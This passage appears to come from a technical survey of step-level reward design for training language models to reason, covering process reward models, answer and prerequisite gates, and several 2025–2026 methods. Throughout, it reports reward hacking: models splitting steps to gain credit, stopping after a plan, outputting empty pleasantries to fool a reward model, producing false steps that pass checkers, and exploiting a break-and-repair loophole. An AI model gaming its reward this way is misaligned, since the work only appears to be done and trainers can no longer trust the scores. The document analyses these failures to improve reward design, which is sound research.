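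There is less evidence on real mathematics. When trained on a set of competition problems, the method raised accuracy on those problems to 25.8%, against 20.3% for GRPO, and on the 2025 HMMT contest to 37.9%, against 35.4%. It scored lower than GRPO on the 2025 AIME, 53.5% against 56.0%. In a harder test, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems it had never solved in 16 attempts of up to 8,000 tokens. Progressive point matching beat the best alternative, which puts part of a reference solution in the prompt.

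Oddly, when the test allowed 16,000 tokens, training with a limit of 4,000 worked as well as or better than training with 8,000. The model never finished within 4,000 tokens, so it learned only from partial progress, whereas with 8,000 it began to guess early to fit an answer in. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics experiments ran under these tight limits, while their proof applies to training with room to finish. The proof's guarantee therefore can't explain those results.

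### Finding the error instead of scoring the steps

A process reward model's scores are hard to interpret because there is no right answer to whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.7. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model only to find the first mistake, whose position does have a right answer. It takes the first step scoring below 0.8 to be the mistake. In a wrong attempt, tokens before that step get a value of 0.5 and the rest get 0. All tokens in a right attempt get 1. The method then subtracts the group's average from these values but does not divide by the standard deviation.

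Unlike VeriGate, this approach also changes the credit in groups with both right and wrong answers. Suppose a group has one clean solution, one lucky answer, one late slip and one early error, with two steps of equal length. The group average is then 0.56, so the late slip's correct multiplication gets −0.06 and its bad subtraction gets −0.56. Ordinary GRPO would give both −1. The lucky answer's false 46 still gets the same credit as the clean solution's 48, because the checker is applied only to attempts with wrong final answers.

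If the model flags a mistake too early, some correct steps lose credit, and if it flags one too late, a false step gains credit. On 1,700 wrong solutions with human-labelled errors, the model with a threshold of 0.8 found the exact step in 63.2% of cases, flagged too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and missed the error in 4.5%. Liu and colleagues give no prefix credit when the model finds no error, so only late flags reward a false step. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would cut late flags to 4.5% but cause more early ones.

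The method averaged 35.4% across eight test sets with a 4-billion-parameter base model, compared with 33.7% for GRPO. It scored 38.0% to GRPO's 36.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 44.8% to 42.9% with an instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation is the fairer baseline, and the method beat it by 1.4, 1.0 and 1.5 points. A weighted sum with 80% of its weight on average step scores did worse than GRPO with all three models, but this is only weak evidence about sums that weight the answer more heavily than the steps.

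Credit values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave almost identical averages, but 0.9, nearly the value of a right answer, gave 33.0%, lower than GRPO. Models also learned to split their reasoning into many tiny steps, which let more of the text count as correct before the first mistake. Withholding credit from the end of the prefix, over a length equal to the prompt's, reduced the splitting and raised the average from 34.4% to 35.4%.

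### Do good openings lead anywhere?

Liu and colleagues argue that failed attempts contain correct opening steps worth keeping. According to their reward model, 88% of wrong attempts had at least one correct step, and the first mistake came about a third of the way through on average. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, all 32 full attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded. Some of those successes may have come from trying more often, since the test allowed 32 continuations from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem.

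Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a better-matched test in *InT*, using 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times in a row. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from each starting point.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| Problem and correct opening | 31 | 0.073% |
| Problem, correct opening and original mistake | 29 | 0.071% |
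| Problem, correct opening and corrected step | 80 | 1.56% |

Continuing from a correct opening gave the model no advantage over starting again. It still reached the same hard step and failed in much the same way. Its success rate rose, by a factor of about 20, only when it was given the next step. For problems this hard, rewarding the opening reinforces what the model can already do but does not help it get past the hard step.

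The corrections came from the same 4-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues showed it a failed attempt beside a reference solution and asked it to find the first mistake and write a single replacement step. Comparing two texts is easier than solving the problem. Without the reference solution, the model's corrections solved 47 problems and raised average success only to 0.17%.

Training on the corrections uses no step reward. The model first learns by imitation to write the correct opening followed by the corrected step, and then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. In a trial on 235 problems, the model solved 202 with this imitation data and 162 when the data left out the opening. It solved only 111 when the data also included the rest of the successful solution, perhaps because copying whole solutions leaves the model less to explore. After reinforcement learning,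 accuracy on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, an olympiad benchmark, was nearly 14% higher than the starting model's. That gain includes any improvement ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced without the corrections, and the training pool contained other problems from the same benchmark.

### Choosing between the two gates

The case for the answer gate is that step scores on wrong answers are misleading. Without a gate, about a third of the wrong answers in the H²R experiment had a process score of 3 or more, and the models that Agrawal and colleagues trained on step scores alone learned to get high scores from one particular scorer. The case for the opposite gate is that step scores on wrong answers are often all a model can learn from on hard problems.

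Much of this conflict disappears when groups with a right answer are considered separately from groups without one. An answer-gated bonus changes only the first kind, and VeriGate's step scores change only the second, so one system can use both. The worst fault of an ungated sum is that it can rank a wrong attempt above a right one, which can't happen in a group where every attempt is wrong. But training on such a group can still make a plausible false step more likely, and the model can carry that habit over to other problems.

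The size of that danger depends on the checker. Agrawal and colleagues found that their process reward model's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. The scores were therefore least reliable on the problems where the method depends on them most. Matching against known results is more reliable, as the two Gemini judges show.

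The model's success rate matters in two ways. It determines how many groups are all wrong, and it tends to go together with how many failed attempts contain a correct step to reward. Let q be the share of failed attempts in which a given step is right. If the checker accepts right steps with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the share of accepted steps that are really right is

q·t / (q·t + (1 − q)·f)

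A cautious rule is to give credit for steps in failed attempts when groups with no correct attempts are common and clearly more than half of the credited steps are right. If less than half are right, training may still help if the checker's mistakes fall on many different steps, but not if it keeps passing the same false step.

Suppose a designer samples eight attempts per problem and can use one of two checkers. The strict one checks steps against a reference solution (t = 0.9, f = 0.05), and the lenient one checks them without one (t = 0.7, f = 0.3).

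| Success rate | All-wrong groups | Failed attempts with the right step | Checker | Accepted steps that are right | Step credit on failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 20% | Strict | 82% | Little to gain |
| 2% | 85% | 20% | Strict | 82% | Yes |
| 2% | 85% | 20% | Lenient | 37% | No |
| 2% | 85% | 2% | Strict | 27% | No |

At a success rate of 30%, the answer reward provides a signal in most groups, and an answer-gated bonus can refine the solutions. A better checker would solve the problem in the third row, but even a good checker is not enough in the last row, because almost every step it could accept is wrong. There, the model needs easier problems, sub-questions or corrected steps before step credit can help.

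The designer can read 100 accepted steps from all-wrong groups to estimate the share of such steps that are right. The standard error is at most 5 points, so a result above 60% is reasonably safe. The designer has to repeat this check during training because the model will learn to produce false steps that pass. If f rises from 0.05 to 0.25 in the second row, the share falls from 82% to 47%, and the designer should stop giving step credit.

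## Withholding the answer's reward when a step is wrong

Successful and failed attempts can each contain both good and bad steps. A step-gated answer reward, r = s·y, multiplies the answer's reward y by a step score s that is 0 when a step is wrong, so an attempt that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step receives no reward.

Compared with the plain outcome reward, this gate changes a rollout's reward only when y = 1 and s = 0. If the model answers a share p of problems correctly, and a share φ of its right answers contain a flawed step, the gate acts on p × φ of all rollouts. With φ = 0.3, that is 12% of rollouts when p = 0.4 and 0.6% when p = 0.02. The gate affects other rollouts in the same group only through the group mean. If the group's only right answer contains a flawed step, a hard gate also removes the group's only reward signal.

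### How often right answers contain wrong steps

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate about 1,000 solutions to competition problems, then judged every step.

| | Every step right | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong answer | 18 | 591 |

Half of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step. But 566 of the 916 steps in those flawed solutions were correct, so a gate that withholds the reward from the whole rollout mostly withholds it from correct steps.

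Other measurements are lower. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model as a judge and found flaws in 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards, its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed near 30%. The share also varied widely with the type of question. For a 32-billion-parameter model after outcome-only training, it was 15.5% on the 2024 AIME and 45.7% on GPQA, where a model can guess among the listed options.

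The rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the flaws in solutions where a 4-billion-parameter model reached the right answer into six types. The most common was an operation whose preconditions the model never checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another was an error that could not affect the result, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. A reward designer might accept both in a word problem but not in a proof.

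"Miracle steps", in which the correct expression appears after a confused derivation, are a more serious flaw because the model may be recalling the answer. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Larger models' reasoning was sometimes flawed too. On 32 questions where all of the small model's correct answers came from unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were flawed. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates are far higher than one should expect on ordinary problems.

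### What checker errors cost

Suppose a model produces 1,000 solutions with right answers, and 10% of them contain a flawed step. The checker misses 20% of the flawed solutions and rejects 5% of the sound ones.

| | Keeps its reward | Loses its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution (900) | 855 | 45 |
| Flawed solution (100) | 20 | 80 |

The gate reduces the flawed share of rewarded solutions from 10% to 2.3%, but it withholds the reward from 45 sound solutions as well as 80 flawed ones, so 36% of the solutions it penalises are sound. It improves training only if penalising a sound solution does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as penalising a flawed one does good.

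With a miss rate m and a false-rejection rate f, false rejections outnumber the flaws caught when

φ < f / (f + 1 − m)

The threshold here is 5.9%. If the gate works, it can push φ below that threshold, where its checker is no longer good enough. At φ = 3%, for example, the same checker catches 24 flawed solutions but rejects about 49 sound ones.

The 5% has to apply to the whole solution. If the checker instead has an independent 5% chance of rejecting each sound step, it rejects 23% of sound five-step solutions, or 204 of the 900. To keep false rejections below the 80 flaws caught, it would have to reject less than about 1.8% of sound steps.

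Untrained checkers tend to be too strict. On Ding and colleagues' benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. Such models often objected to minor issues like unsimplified fractions. After training to locate errors, the same model found 91.4% of the flawed solutions, and only 12.5% of its flags were false. The share of false flags would be higher in a training run where flaws are rarer than in the benchmark.

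Errors in checking the answer add to this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right. A step gate can't restore the reward those responses lost, because it can only take reward away.

### Reducing the reward instead of removing it

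Ding and colleagues used their trained checker in a softer gate. A correct answer earns 1 if the reasoning is sound and 1 − λ if it is flawed, while a wrong answer earns −1. Setting λ to 2 would give the hard gate, since a correct answer with flawed reasoning would then earn the same as a wrong answer. Their default is λ = 1, so such an answer earns 0.

Adding 1 to each of these rewards turns 1, 0 and −1 into 2, 1 and 0, which is y + s·y. The added constant has no effect in GRPO, so lowering the reward for a correct answer with flawed steps is equivalent to giving a bonus for sound steps only when the answer is correct.

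Let α be the share of sound right answers in a group and β the share of wrong ones. A flawed right answer falls below the group mean when

α / β > 2/λ − 1

With λ = 1, this happens once clean solutions outnumber wrong answers. In the baker's original group of eight, with one clean solution and six wrong answers, the lucky answer still gets +0.90. If the model improves and a group has five clean solutions, one lucky answer and two wrong ones, the lucky answer gets −0.44. The rule therefore still reinforces lucky answers when the model has few clean solutions to learn from.

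There is some evidence that this matters. In a preliminary trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed right answers the same reward as wrong ones. The model ended up better on the 2024 AIME than with outcome rewards alone, but it improved more slowly at first. They then varied the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model. (The paper's table seems to list 1 − λ in place of λ for two of the settings; the values here follow its formula.)

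| λ | Reward for a flawed right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome reward) | 1 | 32.1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 36.8 |
| 4/3 | −1/3 | 39.6 |

The score was still rising at the largest penalty tested, so the best setting may be closer to a hard gate than the default is. Only λ changes between rows, so the rise is fairly direct evidence that the condition helps.

In a 32-billion-parameter model, the default penalty raised the average score on six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8%. The share of answers that the automatic judge flagged as flawed fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA. Human readers checked 60 correct answers from each model and found flaws in 15 without the penalty and 9 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

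Ding and colleagues got worse results with a graded step score, which rewarded the share of steps before the first detected error. The model learned to leave out low-confidence steps, and its progress stalled.

### Valuing a chain by its worst step

A gate over a whole chain of reasoning is a conjunction: every step has to be right. With graded scores, one way to express this is to take the minimum. *Stop Summation* does so in a method called PURE. If a process reward model gives the n steps scores r₁ to r_n, and step w has the lowest, the return for step t is

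G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Suppose three steps score 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5. Adding each step's score to all later ones gives returns of 0.7, −0.1 and 0.5, so training encourages both the good step before the mistake and the step that builds on the mistake. Using the minimum instead of the sum gives −0.6, −0.6 and 0. The sound first step then takes the full penalty, as it would under an outcome reward, on the grounds that it led to the bad one. Five extra steps scoring 0.8 at the start would raise the summed return by 4 without changing the minimum.

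This explains how the sum produced the model that planned without solving. One training response had three planning steps followed by six solving steps. The reward model scored the plans highly and correctly gave the mistakes in the solution low scores, so stopping after the plan was the easiest way to increase the total reward.

Training with the sum of step rewards collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the same reward model, training with the minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps. However, the comparison doesn't include an average or a capped sum, either of which might have prevented the collapse without requiring every reasoning step to be correct.

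On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, PURE averaged 49.3% with step scores alone, against 48.3% with answer rewards alone. Adding answer rewards on a tenth of the problems raised PURE's average to 53.3%. Nearly all of this combined version's lead over answer rewards alone came from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where it solved 33 and the answer-only version solved 24. Without AMC23, the combined version averaged 46.0% and the answer-only version 45.3%. On the two other base models, the combined version's lead stays above 3 points without AMC23.

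The minimum is unreliable when the step scores are wrong. Without answer rewards, PURE's training also failed. At about training step 270, the model began to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it scored these openings highly without accounting for the missing solution that should have followed.

### Linking every step to the answer

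A product of probabilities is another way to express the conjunction. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call their version Conditional Reward Modeling. Their reward model estimates h_t, the probability that step t makes the first fatal mistake, given that all earlier steps were sound. A solution is still sound after step t if it was sound before and step t doesn't spoil it, so

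S_t = S_(t−1) × (1 − h_t)

Starting from S₀ = 1, the probability that the whole solution of T steps is sound is

S_T = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

To turn this into step rewards, they use log S_t as a potential and reward each step t with the change in potential, log(1 − h_t). If h is 0.1 at one step and 0.5 at the next, the rewards are −0.11 and −0.69, and their total, −0.80, is the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each reward is at most zero, so adding extra steps can't raise the total.

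Zhang and colleagues appeal to the 1999 shaping theorem, but their potential isn't zero at the end of a rollout. The total reward is therefore log S_T, and maximising its average is not the same as maximising the chance of success. Suppose one policy always writes solutions with a 50% chance of being right, while another writes solutions with a 90% chance four times out of five and a 1% chance otherwise. The second succeeds 72% of the time, but its average reward is −1.0, lower than the first policy's −0.69, because the logarithm heavily penalises solutions with a very low chance of being right.

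The method also treats any solution with a right final answer as free of fatal mistakes, and trains the reward model to give every step in that solution a low h. It would therefore count the false 46 as sound. The product makes each step depend on the earlier ones, but it doesn't withhold reward from right answers reached by wrong steps.

As a training signal it worked well. The table averages the paper's results on six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

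| Step reward | Without answer rewards | With answer rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9% | – |
| Worst step (PURE) | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional probabilities | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary process reward model, reward rose sharply while accuracy fell and responses became repetitive. The conditional version avoided this. The exact margins are uncertain because the tests were small. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the conditional version solved 13 without answer rewards and 10 with them. The comparison also may not isolate the effect of the formula, because PURE's original reward model was trained on human labels and the one used here was trained on sampled continuations.

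### Where DeepSeekMath-V2 multiplies and where it adds

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the reward depended on the format and on how close the score was to an expert's. A verifier could then earn full reward for correctly failing a bad proof while inventing the reasons, which is the lucky answer again. So they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems were real, and multiplied its score into the reward:

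R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both quality figures and the training signal, so some of the increase may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly rather than writing better analyses.

The model that writes the proofs has a different reward. It produces a proof and an assessment of that proof, and earns

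R = R_format × (0.76·R_Y + 0.24·R_Z)

where R_Y is the proof's score and R_Z is itself a product, the accuracy of the self-assigned score times the quality of the assessment. The proof and the assessment are therefore added, not multiplied.

Adding the rewards for the proof and the honest report, rather than multiplying them, lets an honest report of a failed proof earn more than a false claim of success. Ignoring half marks, the honest report earns 0.24 and the false claim earns zero, whereas multiplication would give both zero. The sum also avoids rewarding a model for failing on purpose, which rewards for honest failure can encourage. A model that succeeds with probability p and always reports failure earns 0.24 + 0.52p on average, which is more than the 0.24 for deliberate failure whenever p is above zero.

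The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a very large amount of test-time computation. This result shows that such rewards can work in a model far larger than those in most of these experiments. Shao and colleagues did not train a version that multiplies the proof and assessment scores, so we can't tell from their results which rule is better.

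### Whether outcome rewards already select for sound steps

Outcome rewards already favour sound reasoning to some extent, and a gate would be unnecessary if they favoured it strongly enough. In the counts from Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 92% of the solutions without a wrong step ended in the right answer, compared with 25% of the others, although easier problems account for part of that gap.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supports this view with a theorem and with a stricter measure of success, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be right. Outcome-only training improved results on that measure. This is compatible with the *FAPO* run, in which a constant 30% of right answers had flawed reasoning. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and that share stays at 30%, right answers with sound reasoning rise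 from 28% to 42% of all attempts, even though a right answer is no more likely than before to have sound reasoning.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to judge solutions. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and predicts whether the outcome is right. It earns reward only for the prediction about the outcome. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, higher than that of a 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels.

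The paper's explanation is that checking steps helps to predict the outcome. Let Z be the judge's written reasoning, L the true step labels, D the true outcome, R what the model has worked out before it starts to reason, and P_e its error rate on outcomes. Then

I(Z; L | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | L, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning carries about the steps. The right side is the judge's initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus both the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate and the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known.

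Lucky answers increase that last term. If the outcome label comes from the final answer, a judge that spots the false 46 and rejects the solution loses its reward. In the earlier counts, knowing only whether a solution contains a wrong step removes 0.24 of the 0.96 bits of uncertainty about its answer. If the full step labels revealed no more than that, the guarantee would no longer hold once the judge got more than about 4% of outcomes wrong. Above that error rate, the judge might still learn to check steps, but the theorem would not explain why.

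The argument also fails if the judge can guess the outcome without reasoning, or if the model is too weak to put its checks into words. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse. On agent tasks, where failure often comes from an action the agent never took, step checking improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

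Written reasoning seems to be essential. A version that labeled steps without first writing out its reasoning improved at checking steps by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which also scores steps directly, learned little from outcomes alone. When it chose among 128 solutions to each problem, it was right 38.2% of the time, less often than majority voting. Training it with the first mistake marked in a tenth of the wrong solutions raised this to 47.6%, and marking the first mistake in all of them raised it to 56.6%.

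A wrong step that doesn't change the answer matters less in a solver than in a judge. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether that reasoning would lead a separate checker to the same answer. Outcome rewards alone did not ensure either, but a joint reward that targets both improved them without lowering accuracy. A designer can therefore start with an outcome-only run and have people check a sample of right answers every few hundred steps. If φ falls below the checker's threshold with outcome rewards alone, gating the answer's reward on correct steps would do more harm than good.

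## Paying for a step only when its prerequisites hold

Prerequisite gating extends the step-gated answer reward to the steps themselves, so that each step earns reward only if the earlier steps it builds on are right. The designer therefore needs a dependency graph, with a node for each step and an arrow from each step to the steps that use its result.

Suppose the baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 5 bags of 4 rolls, and then sells the remaining rolls for $2 each. How much do the remaining rolls bring in? The solution has four results:

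- A: 6 × 8 = 48 rolls baked
- B: 5 × 4 = 20 rolls sold in bags
- C: 48 − 20 = 28 rolls left
- D: 28 × $2 = $56

C uses A and B, and D uses C, so the arrows are A → C, B → C and C → D. The ancestors of D are A, B and C. A and B don't depend on each other, so a solution can start with either.

Suppose a rollout starts with 6 × 8 = 54 and makes no other mistake. It continues with 5 × 4 = 20, 54 − 20 = 34 and 34 × $2 = $68. Three ways of assigning credit give very different results for this rollout.

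| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each calculation alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Credit steps before the first mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit a step if it and its ancestors are right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Credit by position gives the correct bag count 0 only because it comes after an unrelated mistake in the rollout. If the count had come first, the same rule would have given it 1. Credit by dependence gives it 1 in either order.

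A prerequisite gate changes a reward only when a step passes its own check while an ancestor fails. If the checker compares each result with a reference value, 34 and $68 both fail their own checks, so the gate changes nothing. It would matter only if a second mistake cancelled the first and brought the rollout back to 28. The gate's effect therefore depends on how much the step checks already account for the dependence between steps.

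A dependency graph can also show whether later steps use a given step. For example, a rollout might correctly note that 6 trays and 5 bags make 11 containers but never use that total. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) treats such steps as redundant and passes credit backwards from the final answer through the graph, so steps the answer doesn't depend on receive little.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the graph in both directions on logic problems. Its method, PROOF-R1, has the model cite the premises and earlier steps behind each conclusion. A solver then searches for a case in which the cited statements are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows, and later steps may rely on it. The method also traces the citations back from the final answer and gives the answer's advantage only to the steps it reaches.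 It then adds a separate advantage for passing verification, so a false step that a correct answer cites can still share in the answer's credit, and only the verification term lowers its total advantage.

### Hard gates in a visual agent

*ViStep-RL*, by Chen and colleagues, is the most direct test of prerequisite gates. It trains agents that see images one at a time. When the next image arrives, the previous one leaves the prompt along with any text the agent read from it, so the agent has to save what it will need. In one task, the agent reads a word on each of three images and later has to say which image showed "think". The graph for this task has eight nodes: three readings, three memory records, one retrieval and the answer.

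Under ViStep-RL's product rule, a subgoal counts only if it and all its ancestors pass their checks. Progress is the share of subgoals that count, and each action is rewarded by how much it changes progress. The penalty for an error equals the value of one average subgoal. Retrieval steps are a partial exception, because during training they also earn credit for each required record they recover, even before their prerequisites hold.

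Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model under several variants of this reward. The table shows strict completion, which requires every subgoal and the answer to hold, on the 500 main test episodes and another 200 held-out episodes.

| Training variant | 500 episodes | 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.8% (129) | 15.5% (31) |
| No prerequisite gates | 25.2% (126) | 14.5% (29) |
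| Random graph | 24.6% (123) | – |
| No progress reward, only error costs | 23.8% (119) | 12.5% (25) |
| No gate on the answer | 23.4% (117) | 14.5% (29) |
| Accumulated progress instead of changes | 22.6% (113) | 12.0% (24) |

Removing every gate reduced the number of successful episodes by three out of 500, which is well within chance. Oddly, removing only the answer's gate reduced it by twelve. Each variant comes from one training seed, so differences of this size may just be variation between runs. The random graph, a control that keeps the gates but scrambles their prerequisites, came within six episodes of the real one. These results give little reason to think that the correct prerequisites mattered.

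The design of the checks may explain this. In this benchmark, each step's own check already tests the dependencies that the graph's arrows represent. For example, a memory record passes only if it cites the successful reading that produced its text. A step can therefore rarely pass when its prerequisites fail, so the gates mostly affect when credit arrives. The experiment compares checking dependencies in both the gate and the step's own check with checking them in the step's own check alone.

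In *StructRL*'s robot tasks, the checks don't overlap in this way. A simulator can detect that the lunch box is closed whether or not the food is inside. The gate still added little. Rewarding subtasks without a gate raised success from 41.3% to 47.4% on kitchen tasks and from 91.2% to 94.7% on tabletop tasks. Scaling the rewards by speed added 0.5 points on kitchen tasks and 1.2 on tabletop tasks, and gating added another 1.3 and 0.5. The full method's kitchen scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across three evaluations, so the gating gains are too small to separate from noise.

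### Paying for progress once or repeatedly

The largest difference in the ViStep-RL ablation came from rewarding accumulated progress, which rewards the same progress repeatedly, instead of rewarding only changes in progress. The model succeeded in 16 fewer episodes with the accumulated reward, which also did slightly worse than no progress reward. The 95% interval for the advantage of rewarding changes is 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points, which accounts for the choice of test episodes but not for variation between training runs. The difference was similar on held-out episodes.

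A small calculation shows how accumulation can go wrong. Suppose a task allows eight actions and has four subgoals, the last of which is the answer. One agent completes a subgoal with every second action and finishes the task. Another completes three subgoals in its first three actions and then does nothing.

| Agent | Progress after each action | Accumulated progress | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
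| Finishes | 0, ¼, ¼, ½, ½, ¾, ¾, 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Stops early | ¼, ½, ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾ | 5.25 | 0.75 |

Under accumulation, the agent that never answers scores higher than the one that completes the task. Chen and colleagues prove that, with three or more equally weighted subgoals, such pairs of agents always exist once the episode is long enough, and that the gap between their scores grows with the episode's length.

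Their update rule probably makes the problem worse, because it raises or lowers an action's probability according to the sign of its reward. If the reward is accumulated progress, an action that achieves nothing still gets a positive reward once the agent has completed a subgoal, so training reinforces it. If the reward is the change in progress, the same action gets zero reward and has no effect on the update.

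Wrongly counting a subgoal as complete also inflates the reward more when the reward sums progress after each action than when it sums changes in progress. If the checker makes this error on one of four subgoals for ten actions, the sum of progress is too high by 2.5, while the sum of changes is too high by only 0.25 because the intermediate terms cancel.

Rewarding changes still gives credit for unfinished work. As with progressive point matching, an agent that always stops just short of the answer can score higher than one that often finishes. Chen and colleagues prove that only a complete, error-free episode receives the maximum of 1, but the proof doesn't rule out such rankings among imperfect agents.

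### Separating the reward from its placement

The ViStep-RL experiments at 7 billion parameters independently varied whether the reward came from the final answer or from progress through the graph, and whether credit went to the whole episode or to separate actions. The table shows strict completion on 200 episodes.

| Reward | One credit for the whole episode | Separate credit for each action |
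|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Progress through the graph | 54.0% | 60.0% |

The model completed 46.5% of episodes before reinforcement learning, and ordinary GRPO (top left) led to only four more completed episodes. Switching to the graph reward added 5.5 percentage points with whole-episode credit and 6.5 with action credit. Switching to action credit added 5.0 points with the answer reward and 6.0 with the graph reward. The two changes contributed about equally, and their combined gain was close to the sum of their separate gains.

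Each of these differences is only 10 to 13 episodes. The full method's 13.5-point gain over the starting model had a 95% interval of 8 to 19 points, so the single steps of 5 or 6 points are less certain than the combined gain. The top-right cell is also an unusual form of action credit, because rewarding only the answer gives every earlier action zero weight and so trains the model on its answering action alone. The graph reward differs from the answer reward in several ways at once, including partial credit and error penalties. The comparison supports rewarding progress, but it can't show that making the reward depend on prerequisites helped.

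### Discounting dependent steps instead of cancelling them

A hard gate removes all credit from steps that rest on a mistake. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a softer rule, DARS. A language model reads each finished attempt and marks where the agent verifies, breaks or repairs each requirement of the task. For example, a shopping agent might choose a lotion, its size and its scent, then switch to a body wash, which breaks the product type requirement. The size and scent requirements depend on the product type, so they lose part of their credit, while the price requirement keeps full credit.

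A verified requirement with no broken ancestor has a weight of 1. If its nearest broken ancestor is d arrows away, its weight is

w = e^(−λd)

with λ = 1 by default. A broken or unverified requirement contributes nothing. The potential is the sum of the weights of the verified requirements, divided by the number of requirements, and each step earns the change in potential.

The paper's example has the same structure as the baker's graph. Suppose a solution has all four results right, but the model then changes A to 54 and later corrects it.

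| Event | A | B | C | D | Potential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four verified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| A breaks | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| The model withdraws the mistake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.37 |
| The model establishes A again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 |

B keeps its full credit throughout. C and D recover their credit as soon as the break is repaired, provided their own evidence still holds. If the model had also rewritten C as 34, C would need its own repair. With λ = 0, breaking A would remove only A's own quarter. With an infinite λ, the credit for C and D would also drop to zero, as under the product rule in ViStep-RL.

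The changes in the table sum to zero, so the detour adds no reward. But in most of the experiments, DARS limits each step's reward to between −0.3 and +0.3. The three changes then become −0.30, +0.30 and +0.25, and the model gains 0.25 by making a mistake and correcting it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to guarantee that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The learner's discounting and group normalisation would also break such a guarantee.

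A break followed by a repair, which could indicate that a model was exploiting the loophole, occurred in 1.2% to 1.5% of 57,600 training attempts at household tasks, with no upward trend. The limit may have done more harm than good by weakening the signal. In a shopping task, the model succeeded 67.7% of the time without the limit's effect and 63.0% with it.

### What the DARS ablations removed

Three ablations each remove one part of the method. They use text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), a simulated shop (WebShop) and competition mathematics without tools.

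| Removed | Task and model size | Full method | Ablated | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount (λ = 0) | Household, 1.5B | 92.0% | 86.0% | Full method ahead in 4 of 4 paired evaluations |
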